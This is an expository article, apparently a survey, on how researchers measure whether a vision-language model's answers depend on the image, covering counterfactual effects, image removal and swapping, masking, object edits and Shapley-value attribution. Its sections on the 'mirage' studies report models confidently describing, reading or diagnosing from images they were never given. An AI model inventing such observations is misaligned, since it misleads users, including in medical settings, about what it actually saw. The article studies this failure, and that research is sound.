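# Measuring how much a multimodal model's claims are caused by what it sees

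## What it means for an image to cause a claim

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. People use such models to caption photographs, answer questions about charts, read invoices and draft reports on X-rays. The model's claims about an image can be true even when it doesn't make them because of what the image shows, though most readers assume it does. This is an old problem in visual question answering, the task of answering a question about a picture. *Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) recounts that, on the first version of a standard dataset, a model could ignore the picture and still be right about 40% of the time on questions about sport by answering "tennis", and about 90% of the time on questions of the form "Do you see a ...?" by answering "yes".

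Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether a model used the image or could answer from the question alone. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about most current benchmarks. Researchers try to separate the two cases by altering the image, by dividing a prediction among its inputs with Shapley values (a method from game theory for sharing out a joint payoff), or by tracing the image's influence through the model's internals. All of these methods presuppose some notion of an image causing a claim, which is more complicated than it seems.

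### From pixels to words

Most current models chain together a vision encoder, a projector and a language model, according to *LRCP* (2026). The vision encoder is a neural network that turns the patches of an image into vectors (lists of numbers). Developers mostly use an existing encoder, and the survey *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) names CLIP, SigLIP and InternViT as the most popular. The projector converts the encoder's vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The resulting vectors are called image tokens. The language model is a decoder, which writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It receives the image tokens in one sequence with the question's tokens, and its attention mechanism mixes information between them.

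Each image token corresponds to a location in the image, but it may also carry context from elsewhere, as *ConvCue* (2026) points out, so deleting the tokens that lie over a banana may leave information about the banana in other tokens. Some models also depart from the common design of placing image tokens in the language model's input sequence. For example, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, which *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) includes in its tests, feeds the image to the language model through separate cross-attention layers.

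Write $F^v$ for the image tokens, $F^t$ for the text tokens and $y_1, \dots, y_L$ for the words of the answer $Y$. The probability of the answer is then

$$p(Y \mid F^v, F^t) = \prod_{j=1}^{L} p(y_j \mid F^v, F^t, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}).$$

Each word of the output depends on the image, the question and the words before it. Once the output contains "The ripe banana is", that phrase makes "yellow" more likely, whatever the image tokens contain.

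The decoder has usually been trained on a large amount of text before it receives its first image. *Adapting Vision-Language Models for Evaluating World Models* (2025) describes a model whose projector is a single layer with 2.66 million parameters, while its decoder, Gemma 2 2B, had already been trained on two trillion tokens. That much text includes many sentences about yellow bananas. Training on images then adds other regularities. If "two" is the most frequent answer to "How many ...?", a model can often answer correctly without the image, as Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) observe in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*. A model's language prior is the distribution of answers it gives from the text alone. This prior can be strong enough that a model answers "yellow" about bananas that are visibly another colour, as in the opening example of *Do VLMs Answer Without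 Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

One might expect training on images to correct this. Ahmed and colleagues explain why the correction can be weak. Training minimises cross-entropy, roughly the model's average surprise at the right answer. The best model that uses both the image $V$ and the question $Q$ reaches a loss of $H(A \mid Q, V)$, the uncertainty about the answer $A$ that remains given both. The best model that ignores the image reaches $H(A \mid Q)$. The gap between them,

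$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q),$$

is the information that the image adds to the question. Suppose that nine in ten bananas in the training photographs are yellow, that the rest are green, and that the photograph always settles which. Ignoring the photographs then costs 0.47 bits per question on average, against a full bit if the colours were evenly split. On any single yellow banana it costs only 0.15 bits. The argument is about ideal models, so it shows how little pressure there may be to use the image; whether a given model does use it remains a matter for experiment.

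Relying on the prior is not always a mistake. Niu and colleagues separate the "bad" habit of tying bananas to yellow from the "good" context that a "what colour" question should be answered with a colour. Some questions are also about what is usually true, so the prior is what should determine the answer. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asks both what colour the strawberry in the picture is and what colour strawberries usually are. The right answer to the second question is red, regardless of the picture.

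### The total effect and its reference input

To ask whether an image caused an answer is to ask what the model would have answered with something else in the image's place. The total effect of the image puts a number on this:

$$\mathrm{TE}(a;\, v, v_0) = p(a \mid q, v) - p(a \mid q, v_0).$$

Here $a$ is an answer, $q$ the question, $v$ the image and $v_0$ the reference input, meaning whatever the experimenter substitutes for the image. The question, the instructions and the model stay the same. (Niu and colleagues, who brought this vocabulary to visual question answering, define a total effect of image and question together; here only the image changes.)

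The experimenter has to substitute the image, because observing ordinary use would be misleading. People who photograph tennis matches ask which sport it is, so the answer "tennis" would be correlated with tennis pictures even if the model had no access to them.

In a made-up example, a model is asked "What colour is the banana?" With no image, it gives "yellow" a probability of 0.90. The probability rises to 0.97 with a photograph of a yellow banana, and falls to 0.80 when the banana in that photograph is recoloured green.

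| Image | Reference input | Total effect on "yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Green banana | No image | 0.80 − 0.90 = −0.10 |
| Green banana | Yellow banana | 0.80 − 0.97 = −0.17 |
| Yellow banana | No image | 0.97 − 0.90 = +0.07 |
| Yellow banana | Green banana | 0.97 − 0.80 = +0.17 |

The green banana photograph changes the probability of "yellow" by −0.10 compared with no image and by −0.17 compared with the yellow banana photograph. The first effect measures how far the photograph moves the model from its guess without an image. The second measures the difference that the fruit's colour makes, and it is larger because the yellow photograph raises the probability by 0.07. An effect reported without its reference input is close to meaningless. The result also depends on what the experimenter records, because "yellow" is the most probable answer in all three conditions and recording only the top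 answer would show no effect.

The choice of scale can reverse a comparison. The green banana moves the model further from its guess than the yellow one does in probability (0.10 against 0.07), but the yellow banana moves it further in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$ (1.28 against 0.81). This is because going from 0.90 to 0.97 cuts $1-p$ by more than two thirds.

A missing image is an unusual input with problems of its own, so it isn't a neutral reference. Niu and colleagues assumed a random guess with equal probabilities because their networks could not process an empty input. Meivar, Perek and colleagues (2026), in *Ill-Posed by Design*, gave one model, Molmo-7B-D, a uniform grey image because it returned nothing when they withheld the picture. Ahmed and colleagues use a black image, and point out that ordinary training never supervises the response to a missing one. If, as they suppose,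 the model fills the gap by averaging over the pictures that the question makes likely, then the 0.90 is already an answer about a typical banana photograph.

### When the prior would have given the same answer

With the yellow banana, the model's answer is true, and removing the photograph lowers its probability by only 0.07. The difference could not have exceeded 0.10, because the model already gives "yellow" a probability of 0.90 without the photograph. The small difference therefore doesn't show that the model made little use of the photograph. Even a model that read the colour perfectly from the pixels, and would have answered "purple" to a purple banana, could produce it.

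Philosophers call this overdetermination, where an effect has several causes that are each sufficient on their own. It is a standing problem for the counterfactual account of causation associated with David Lewis, in which an event depends on a cause if it would not have happened without that cause. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) repeats a classic example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and it shatters. The bottle would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown, so by this test the shattering depends on neither rock. In a variant called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, doubts about how the theory handled preemption led Lewis to revise it fairly radically. The yellow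 banana might be a case of either kind, and the figures 0.97 and 0.90 do not show which.

Mueller is concerned with redundant parts inside a network, but he concedes that causes there often add up rather than substitute for one another, so each has some measurable effect. The 0.07 may be such an effect. Pictures can also contain redundancy. Meivar and colleagues note that when several visual cues each justify the same label, masking one may change nothing. They avoid this problem by asking for an object's physical size from a single photograph, because no one cue is enough to answer that question.

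The more common remedy is to use an image that contradicts the prior. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, call an example prior-consistent when the image and the learned expectation support the same answer, and prior-conflicting when they do not. A model can give the right number of legs for an ordinary peacock by counting them or by recalling that birds have two. If the picture shows a three-legged peacock, only counting gives the right answer. In the score developed by Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues, an image that merely reinforces the prior likewise counts as no evidence of grounding. In the banana case, only the recoloured photograph shows that the fruit's colour affects the output.

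A clear effect is evidence that the answer depends on the image, but a small effect measured against a single reference is weak evidence that it does not. Showing that a model ignores its images would require swapping many of them and seeing no change. Ahmed and colleagues define grounding similarly, as the average divergence between the answer distributions for two images that could each accompany the same question. This average is zero only if the image never changes the answer distribution.

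### Correct, dependent, grounded, reported

The sentence "The model saw that the banana was green" conflates four properties of a claim: it is correct, it depends on the image, it depends on the relevant part of the image, and the model says that it saw what it claims. The following cases show that a claim can have some of these properties without the others.

| Case | Correct | Depends on the image | Depends on the relevant part | Model says it saw it |
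|---|---|---|---|---|
| The photograph failed to upload; the model writes "I can see a yellow banana", and the user's banana is yellow | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A green banana looks yellow under an orange lamp; the model writes "I can see that it is yellow" because of those pixels | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A green banana lies among green leaves; the model writes "Green" because of the leaves | Yes | Yes | No | No |
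| The model writes "Green" because of the colour of the fruit | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The failed upload is a realistic case. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 about images without supplying them, and on average the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Such a description cannot depend on an image, but it may still be correct. Ahmed and colleagues call reporting only what was observed "honesty in its narrowest sense", and the description fails that standard even if it is true.

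A claim is grounded when the model makes it because of what the relevant part of the image shows. The leaves in the table show why dependence on the image as a whole is not enough, and real cases can be harder to sort. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) pairs the caption "Some women are playing __ on the beach" with a picture in which the women play soccer and some men play volleyball. If a model fills in "volleyball", the answer alone does not show whether the model followed the language prior or took the word from the men.

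To test for grounding, the experimenter has to alter one region and leave the rest. *Evidence-RL* (2026) replaces the image tokens of a region $\Omega$ with the average of neighbouring tokens and measures the drop in the answer's log-probability,

$$s(\Omega) = \log p(a \mid q, v) - \log p(a \mid q, v_{\setminus\Omega}),$$

where $v_{\setminus\Omega}$ is the image after the replacement. It then compares the drop with the drops from regions of the same size elsewhere in the picture, since any damage to an image may disturb the output a little. Overdetermination can defeat this test too: blanking out a yellow banana leaves the prior in place, whereas recolouring it sets the two against each other.

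### Two kinds of faithfulness, two kinds of access

Researchers use the word "faithful" for both measuring tools and models' explanations. A tool is faithful if its result matches what produced the output. A heat map that highlights the banana when the answer came from the prior is not faithful. A model's explanation of its own answer is faithful if the stated reason helped produce that answer. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) checks explanations by editing the visual features that a model cites and asking again. If the model cites a silver sports car as its reason for dating a photograph, editing the car should affect the date. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) varies how much of a line drawing has a given colour to find the point at which a model starts calling the object that colour. It reports that people follow the rules they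 state for such judgements, but vision-language models do not.

An experimenter's access to the model limits what they can establish. With only inputs and outputs, they can change the picture or the question and compare the answers. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that tests of explanations that work this way measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they never examine how the model arrived at either answer. If a service returns text without probabilities, the experimenter also has to estimate the probabilities by repeating the question. With 200 repetitions per condition, the number Asadi and colleagues used for one of their analyses, the 0.07 effect of the yellow banana would have a standard error of about 0.024, which is small enough to detect the effect but too large to measure it precisely.

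An experimenter with access to a model's internals can read and overwrite its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. Mueller observes that this gives complete control over the computation, so the experimenter can set a single component to the value it would have had on a different input. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) applies this method to whole pictures. Midway through an answer, it replaces the stored states of the image tokens with those from an edited picture and leaves the states of the text tokens unchanged. This is more selective than showing the model a new picture, but less natural, because the text states still carry any information they absorbed from the original.

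## Removing, swapping and altering the image

Anyone who can send a model a picture and read its answer can estimate the total effect of the image. Interventions range from leaving the image out to changing one object in it. Finer interventions reveal more about which part of the picture mattered, but they take more work and usually depend on other models to find or redraw the object.

### Leaving the image out

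Most studies that remove the image compare a model's accuracy on a benchmark with and without it. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, write this measure of the importance of vision as

$$V = \mathrm{Acc}(v, q) - \mathrm{Acc}(\varnothing, q),$$

where Acc is the share of correct answers and $\varnothing$ stands for a missing image. Asadi and colleagues divide instead of subtracting, and call the result the mirage score:

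$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}(\varnothing, q)}{\mathrm{Acc}(v, q)}.$$

A model with a mirage score of 100% does just as well without the images. Asadi and colleagues computed the score for GPT-5.1, Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on three general benchmarks (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME) and three medical ones (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM). They used the same prompts with and without the images, so the models still read instructions to answer "based on the microscopy image" when there was no image. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy without the images. The averages for single benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99%, and the medical benchmarks were towards the high end.

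The mirage score does not correct for lucky guesses. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) reports results on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. Qwen3-VL-32B was right 96% of the time with the image and 50% without it, which gives a mirage score of 52% even though the model does no better than chance without the image. Luck explains only part of the result of Asadi and colleagues, though. GPT-5.1 correctly answered 44% of the MicroVQA questions without images, while random guessing among five options would give 20%. Gemini-3-Pro correctly answered 32% of the same questions without images and 69% with them, so the images added 37 percentage points. These published counts seem to contradict their claim that, in every pairing of model and benchmark, the accuracy without images exceeded what the images added.

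The prompts also named the benchmark. In a separate test on two of the benchmarks, naming it raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images, perhaps because its training data included the questions or similar ones.

Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on questions with the images removed. Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried when they added a sentence to the prompt saying that the image had been removed and asking for a best guess with a reason. On MMMU-Pro, the model did better under the original prompt in 23 of 30 subjects and worse in 5. They infer that a model uses hidden patterns in the questions when it answers as if an image were present, but not when it is told to guess. They did not examine the model's internals, and the added sentence may instead have made it more cautious. Either way, developers who screen a benchmark by asking a model to guess will probably miss some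 of the questions it can answer without the image.

The most extreme result concerns ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model, which cannot process images, on 100,000 of the public training questions with the images removed. On held-out questions it beat every frontier vision-language model in the comparison, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. ReXVQA's wording and answer options evidently contain enough regularities to identify the right option without the image. The result doesn't show that the vision-language models exploited those regularities, since they may have reached their lower scores by using the images.

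To test whether a model notices that the image is missing, which accuracy can't show, the same researchers wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories, asked without images. GPT-5 judged each reply and counted it as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty. The average mirage rate was over 60%. Gemini-3-Pro claimed to read a Texas licence plate and to count 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. The researchers also asked Gemini-3-Pro for diagnoses from five kinds of missing medical images, 200 times for each kind, and it named diseases more often than it found nothing wrong or declined.

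Models produced more mirages, or descriptions of images they were not given, when the prompt told them to rely on the visual evidence. Most then did so 90 to 100% of the time. Chat interfaces produced fewer mirages than programming interfaces, but this advantage disappeared when the prompt mentioned an attachment. A high mirage rate is a serious fault, but it doesn't measure image use, because a model could invent freely when the image is missing and still read it carefully when it is there.

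### What belongs to the benchmark and what to the model

High accuracy without images shows that a model can answer the questions without them, but not that it ignored the images when it had them. Asadi and colleagues accept this and say they do not claim that models never use images.

They tried to repair three of the benchmarks by deleting every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. About a quarter of the questions remained. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images was 15.4%, down from 61.5% before the filtering. Much of this drop could come from the filtering itself. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions, so the filter also deletes questions that do require the image. The questions it keeps are those every model got wrong without the image, and an unusual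 number of these probably have a tempting wrong option. That may be why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from random guessing.

Singla and colleagues got almost the opposite result from the same intervention. They collected 540 images from 21 public benchmarks and had Gemini-2.5-Pro write four new questions about each. Three drew on the original question or simpler sub-questions, and the fourth drew only on the image. Six open-weight models answered 40 to 69% of the original questions correctly with the image and 5 to 9% without it. Their accuracy on the new questions without the image was similarly low.

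The four versions were meant to vary the wording while the picture stayed the same. All eleven models did worst on the questions written from the image alone. Qwen3.5-9B fell from 69.3% on the originals to 42.0%, and Phi-4 Multimodal from 49.8% to 10.0%. Singla and colleagues take such drops as a sign that models lean on the text. Their no-image test makes this doubtful, because wording that gets a model to 9% at best without the image can't by itself explain a 27-point drop. The new questions may just be harder. Human reviewers had to correct 42.8% of the answers Gemini supplied for the image-only version.

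Testing the same models on different benchmarks shows most clearly how much the result depends on the questions. *Seeing Is Not Reasoning* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran eight open-weight models on nine benchmarks and reported Visual Dependence, which is one minus the mirage score. Averaged over the models, it was 97.8% on RefCOCO, where the task is to describe a marked region, and 8.3% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions. It was negative on RealWorldQA, but the models scored about 6% there with or without the image, so the ratio means little. The study also replaced each image with a caption written by another model. In roughly a third of the pairings, the model did at least as well with the caption as with the image, so even questions that require visual information may not require the model to see the image.

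Fu and colleagues also found that Visual Dependence falls with size, from 73–74% in models with 1 or 2 billion parameters to 68–70% in those with 30 billion. They suspect that larger language models answer more questions from prior knowledge. This is plausible, but Visual Dependence can fall even when images contribute more to accuracy. Suppose a small model scores 60% with images and 15% without, and a large one scores 80% and 24%. Visual Dependence drops from 75% to 70%, while the contribution of the images grows from 45 points to 56. The observed decline is about as small, and it comes from eight models in three families that also differ in other ways.

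### When the answer is wrong or the picture does not match

All these scores measure only changes between right and wrong answers. Suppose a model answers "brown" when shown a photograph of a green banana in shadow, and "yellow" without the photograph. Both answers are wrong, so $V = 0$ even though the photograph changed the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank raise this objection to accuracy-based measures, along with a second about tasks in which a model judges whether a caption fits a picture. A model that compares a picture of a dog with a caption about a cat will correctly report a mismatch. If the experimenter deletes the picture or swaps it for a random one, a mismatch is still the correct answer. Accuracy is perfect in both conditions, so $V$ is again zero even though the model used the picture.

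Recording whether the answer changed, or how much its probability changed, solves the banana problem but not the caption problem, because there the answer stays the same. The caption problem requires a different reference input, a picture of a cat. Parcalabescu and Frank go further and stop using accuracy altogether, partly because earlier studies that relied on it disagreed about whether models rely more on text or on images.

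### Swapping one image for another

A swapped image has the advantage of being an ordinary input. Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, pair each question with images drawn at random from the rest of the test set and measure how much accuracy falls:

$$P = \frac{1}{Z}\Big(\mathrm{Acc}(v, q) - \mathbb{E}_{v'}\big[\mathrm{Acc}(v', q)\big]\Big).$$

Here $v'$ is the random image and $Z$ is a normalising factor, which can be either the model's own accuracy or the room for improvement over always giving the most common answer. With the first choice, the score is the same as Visual Dependence except that the image is replaced with a wrong one instead of removed. LXMERT, an early vision-language model, scored 69.0% on the dataset VQAv2 with the right images and 36.5% with random ones, which gives a score of 47% under either choice.

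Comparing two models on the same questions can show whether a result comes from the model or the benchmark. On the yes-or-no questions of VQA-CP, a dataset whose answer frequencies differ between training and test, the model CSS scored 83.1% with the right images and 82.5% with random ones, while LMH fell from 73.8% to 60.5%. CSS was more accurate, but the images apparently contributed almost nothing to its accuracy. Gat and colleagues traced its lead to artificial training examples that had shifted its default answers towards those of the test set.

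A random replacement may happen to support the original answer. *SHAPE* (2022) points out that the Perceptual Score averages over replacements with the same label and replacements with a different one, whose effects can cancel out. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, avoid this by choosing the replacement. They put 2,548 yes-or-no questions to eight systems, most of them about whether a finding such as pneumonia is present. They then repeated the finding questions with two other patients' radiographs, one for which the right answer was the same and one for which it was the opposite. Among the answers that were originally correct, they compared the shares that changed:

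$$\mathrm{SSP} = \Pr(\text{change} \mid \text{opposite label}) - \Pr(\text{change} \mid \text{same label}).$$

This difference, the swap specificity premium, is zero for any system that gives the same answer regardless of the picture. The table shows seven of the eight systems. Its last four columns give the percentage of correct answers that changed under each swap, when a black rectangle hid the region that a radiologist had marked as evidence, and when the rectangle hid a comparable region elsewhere.

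| System | Accuracy (%) | Same-label swap | Opposite-label swap | Marked region hidden | Other region hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8 | 22.3 | 53.6 | 29.8 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0 | 25.7 | 48.4 | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2 | 23.9 | 53.5 | 33.5 | 15.3 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6 | 13.6 | 15.0 | too few cases | too few cases |
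| MedGemma-27B-text (receives no image) | 55.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RAD-DINO classifier (image only; finding questions only) | 72.2 | 17.7 | 59.5 | 6.3 | 2.8 |

LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes to every question. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about equally often under both swaps, so its answers did not follow the label. Both models scored below a language model that received no radiographs. That text-only model scored 91.8% on the part of the test where every finding is present, but always answering yes would score 100% there, so the figure reflects how the question set was built.

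Gemma, Qwen and the smaller MedGemma respond to the label but kept about half of their correct answers when the new radiograph called for the opposite answer. The last row of the table is evidence against blaming the language prior for this. The RAD-DINO classifier doesn't take the question as input, yet it kept 40% of its correct answers under the opposite-label swap because it misread the second radiograph. The swap therefore measures a mixture of image use and skill, and a low premium alone can't distinguish a model that ignores images from one that uses them but misreads them. A high premium also doesn't prove that the finding itself caused the answer, because patients with pneumonia differ from others in their medical devices and other diseases too.

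Lotfinia and colleagues also replaced every radiograph with random noise or a photograph of a cat. Gemma, Qwen and the smaller MedGemma then answered no to every finding question they didn't decline. Their accuracy on these images was therefore the share of those questions whose correct answer is no, which reflects their default answer rather than how they use a real radiograph. Gemma declined to answer for most of the cat photographs, giving the reason that "there is no chest".

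### Blurring the image or hiding part of it

Degrading a picture gradually can show how much detail a model's answers require. When Lan and colleagues blacked out three quarters of each picture, the accuracy of seven models on POPE fell from 94–98% to 76–81%. Deleting three quarters of the image tokens lowered the accuracy of two of the models by only about 3%. Lan and colleagues consider these losses small and conclude that visual reliance is shallow. But the remaining quarter of a picture may still show the object, or a kitchen that makes a spoon likely, and both are visual evidence. Information from the deleted tokens may also remain in the tokens that were kept.

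The type of damage matters too. When allowed to answer "unknown", Qwen3-VL-32B did so for 81% of the pictures with heavy noise and 5% of the heavily blacked-out ones, but never when there was no picture.

To find out whether the relevant part of the image matters, Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurs only the region that the question is about. Other models locate the object named in the question and outline it. The Visual Sensitivity Index is then

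$$\mathrm{VSI} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid v, q)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid v_{\text{blur}}, q)\big),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second distribution over next tokens lies from the first. It registers shifts in probability even when the top answer stays the same, and it doesn't depend on whether that answer is right. Across six models and three benchmarks, between 40 and 97% of the examples fell below 0.05, which Zhang counts as insensitive. Blurring the whole picture left only 6% of examples insensitive in the one model for which Zhang reports the comparison. That model clearly used its pictures, even where the blurred region made little difference.

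Zhang argues that the models' encoders register the missing evidence but the language models fail to use it. On 83 insensitive examples, a probe (a small classifier trained on the encoder's activations) could distinguish blurred from clean images 72 to 79% of the time, while the top answer changed in only 2 to 11% of cases. These results don't establish a failure, because detecting the blur doesn't show that it destroyed what the question asks about. A blurred spoon is often still recognisable as a spoon, so the encoder can register the blur while the right answer remains "yes".

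Zhang compared models and found that examples that were insensitive for one model tended to be insensitive for others, with an average rank correlation of 0.40. A low index therefore depends partly on the question and the picture. It also doesn't reliably indicate error. For Qwen3-VL-8B on POPE, the least sensitive fifth of examples had an error rate of 10.5% and the most sensitive fifth had no errors, but on another benchmark, MMVP, the error rate was 15% for the least sensitive fifth and 25% for the most sensitive.

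Covering the object removes more than blurring does. Lan and colleagues took POPE pictures that contained the object being asked about and painted its pixels black. Qwen3-VL-32B answered yes to 96% of the questions with the original pictures and 90% with the altered ones. When a black rectangle covered the object and its immediate surroundings, the figure was 74%. A black shape with the outline of a baseball glove still looks like a baseball glove, which may explain part of the difference. The rectangle hides the outline, but it also hides some of the context. "No" is not clearly the right answer in either case, because something is visibly covered up.

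Any black patch may disturb a model's answers, so Lotfinia and colleagues also hid a second region of the same size, usually the mirror image of the first across the chest. For the three multimodal systems that use the image, hiding the marked region changed answers more often than hiding the second region, by 4 to 20 percentage points. This difference is better evidence of grounding than the raw rate of changed answers. Two radiologists who read the same kind of masked images changed 38.4% and 13.3% of their correct answers, and the RAD-DINO classifier, whose only input is the image, changed 6.3%. Evidence often lies outside the marked region. When two radiologists rated 120 of these regions, one judged that only 58 covered the finding's main location, and the other only 47.

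The models' confidence did not help identify the grounded answers. Qwen3-VL-32B was on average 82.3% confident in the correct answers that changed when the marked region disappeared, and 93.5% confident in those that didn't. One would expect this if a model is more confident in answers that have several sources of support, and if those answers are also harder to overturn.

The same approach can work for longer texts, where each claim needs its own test. CLEAR, a method described in *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), tests a generated report phrase by phrase. It disrupts the image region that a locating model associates with the phrase, then has the vision-language model answer the same query again. If the phrase still appears, it may not depend on what the image shows in that region. But the locating model can be wrong, and if it finds no region,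 CLEAR disrupts the whole image, which is a much cruder test.

### Editing one object

Replacing an object in an image can change the right answer while keeping the picture natural-looking. Lan and colleagues had Gemini-3 replace the object named in each question with an unrelated one, then asked six models whether the original object was there. A model that relies on seeing the object should always answer no. Qwen3-VL-4B still answered yes in 27% of cases, Qwen3-VL-32B in 35% and LLaVA-1.5-7B in 63%. Counting these answers as errors assumes that each edit was clean and left no other copy of the object in the scene.

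The probabilities give a fuller picture. Lan and colleagues tracked the margin

$$\Delta = \log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no}),$$

which is positive when the model favours yes. It was largest for the original pictures and fell after every intervention on the object, including in cases where the answer stayed the same. The models therefore did use the object. But after the replacement the margin was still higher than with no image at all, so a scene in which the object would be at home made "yes" more likely although the object was gone. An experimenter who only deleted the image would count this as visual influence, and it is, but it comes from the wrong part of the picture, like the leaves around the green banana.

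Editing also depends on other software more than any other intervention does. An image generator may change lighting or texture beyond the object, and the model may respond to those changes. For radiographs, where no one can check an edit at a glance, Lotfinia and colleagues used real patients' images and black rectangles. They say that a more faithful test would use radiographs edited to differ only in the finding.

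## Dividing a prediction between image and text with Shapley values

Removing or altering the image does not solve the problem of overdetermination. Shapley values address it by also measuring what each part of the input adds when other parts are missing. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a fair way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. For a vision-language model, the players are parts of the input, and the proceeds are a number taken from the output, usually the probability of the answer.

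### The game and its axioms

Let $N$ be the set of $n$ players. The value function $\mathrm{val}(S)$ is the number that the model produces when the players in the coalition $S$ are present and the experimenter has masked all the others. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[\mathrm{val}(S \cup \{i\}) - \mathrm{val}(S)\big].$$

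The difference in brackets is what player $i$ adds to the coalition $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all $n!$ orders of the players in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The Shapley value is therefore the player's average marginal contribution over all orders.

Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, note that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms at once. Efficiency means that the players' values add up to $\mathrm{val}(N) - \mathrm{val}(\varnothing)$, the change in output from a fully masked input to the full one. Symmetry means that two players that add the same amount to every coalition get the same value. The dummy axiom means that a player that never changes the output gets zero. Additivity means that if one game's value function is the sum of two others, a player's value in it is the sum of its values in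 those two.

The calculation is short with only two players, the text and the image. Suppose the model gives an answer a probability of 0.20 with neither input, 0.70 with the text alone, 0.30 with the image alone and 0.90 with both.

| Order | Text adds | Image adds |
|---|---|---|
| Text first | 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 | 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 |
| Image first | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.55 | 0.15 |

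The two values sum to 0.70, the full change from 0.20 to 0.90. The text accounts for 79% of it and the image for 21%. The total effect of the image, measured with the question in place and the masked image as the reference input, is 0.20. The Shapley value is lower, at 0.15, because half of its weight goes to the image's effect when there is no question, a situation users don't care about.

When the text and image are redundant, so that either alone gives 0.90 and so do both together, the total effect of the image is zero, but text and image each have a Shapley value of 0.35. Likewise, Suzy and Billy, whose rocks reach the bottle together, would each get half the credit, which is better than a measure that gives them none. But the image's 0.35 shows only that the image would have been enough on its own, not that the model used it when it also had the text.

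*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-player game to the current models Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. It reports that existing methods for scoring single tokens tend to rank option letters and punctuation above the parts of the picture that the answer depends on. When a model correctly counted two dogs, for example, two of these methods put no image token in their top ten. Yuan and colleagues compute the image's share from four runs of the model (with everything, without the image, without the text and without either), then rescale the image tokens' scores to match it. Their value function is the log-probability of the whole response, which would change the image's share in the example above only from 21% to 22%. The two-player game is exact and takes little compute, but it can't show which part of the image mattered, so they need a separate method to rank the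 image tokens.

### MM-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank instead made every word and every image patch a player. They designed their method, MM-SHAP, for encoder models, which score how well a caption fits a picture instead of writing text. That score is the value function. For longer captions, they cut the image into more, smaller patches so that the two modalities have similar numbers of players. Most of their examples have 16 patches.

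Parcalabescu and Frank leave out a word by replacing it with a special mask token. They leave out a patch by setting its pixels to zero before the image enters the model, so that no information about it can leak into neighbouring image tokens. Pictures with black squares are unlike most training images, which may distort the scores. A coalition can contain any mixture of words and patches. With $p$ players there are $2^p$ coalitions, or about a trillion for the roughly 40 players of a typical photo caption. They therefore estimate the Shapley values from a sample of $2p+1$ coalitions, 81 in this case.

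The last step is to add up the absolute values for each modality and take the fraction that belongs to text:

$$\Phi_T = \sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j|, \qquad \Phi_I = \sum_{j \in \text{image}} |\phi_j|, \qquad \text{T-SHAP} = \frac{\Phi_T}{\Phi_T + \Phi_I}.$$

This is the textual share of a single prediction. Parcalabescu and Frank average it over a dataset to compare models. They justify the averaging by additivity, but that axiom applies to Shapley values, not to ratios of their absolute values. The average share can still describe a dataset, but without the guarantees of Shapley theory.

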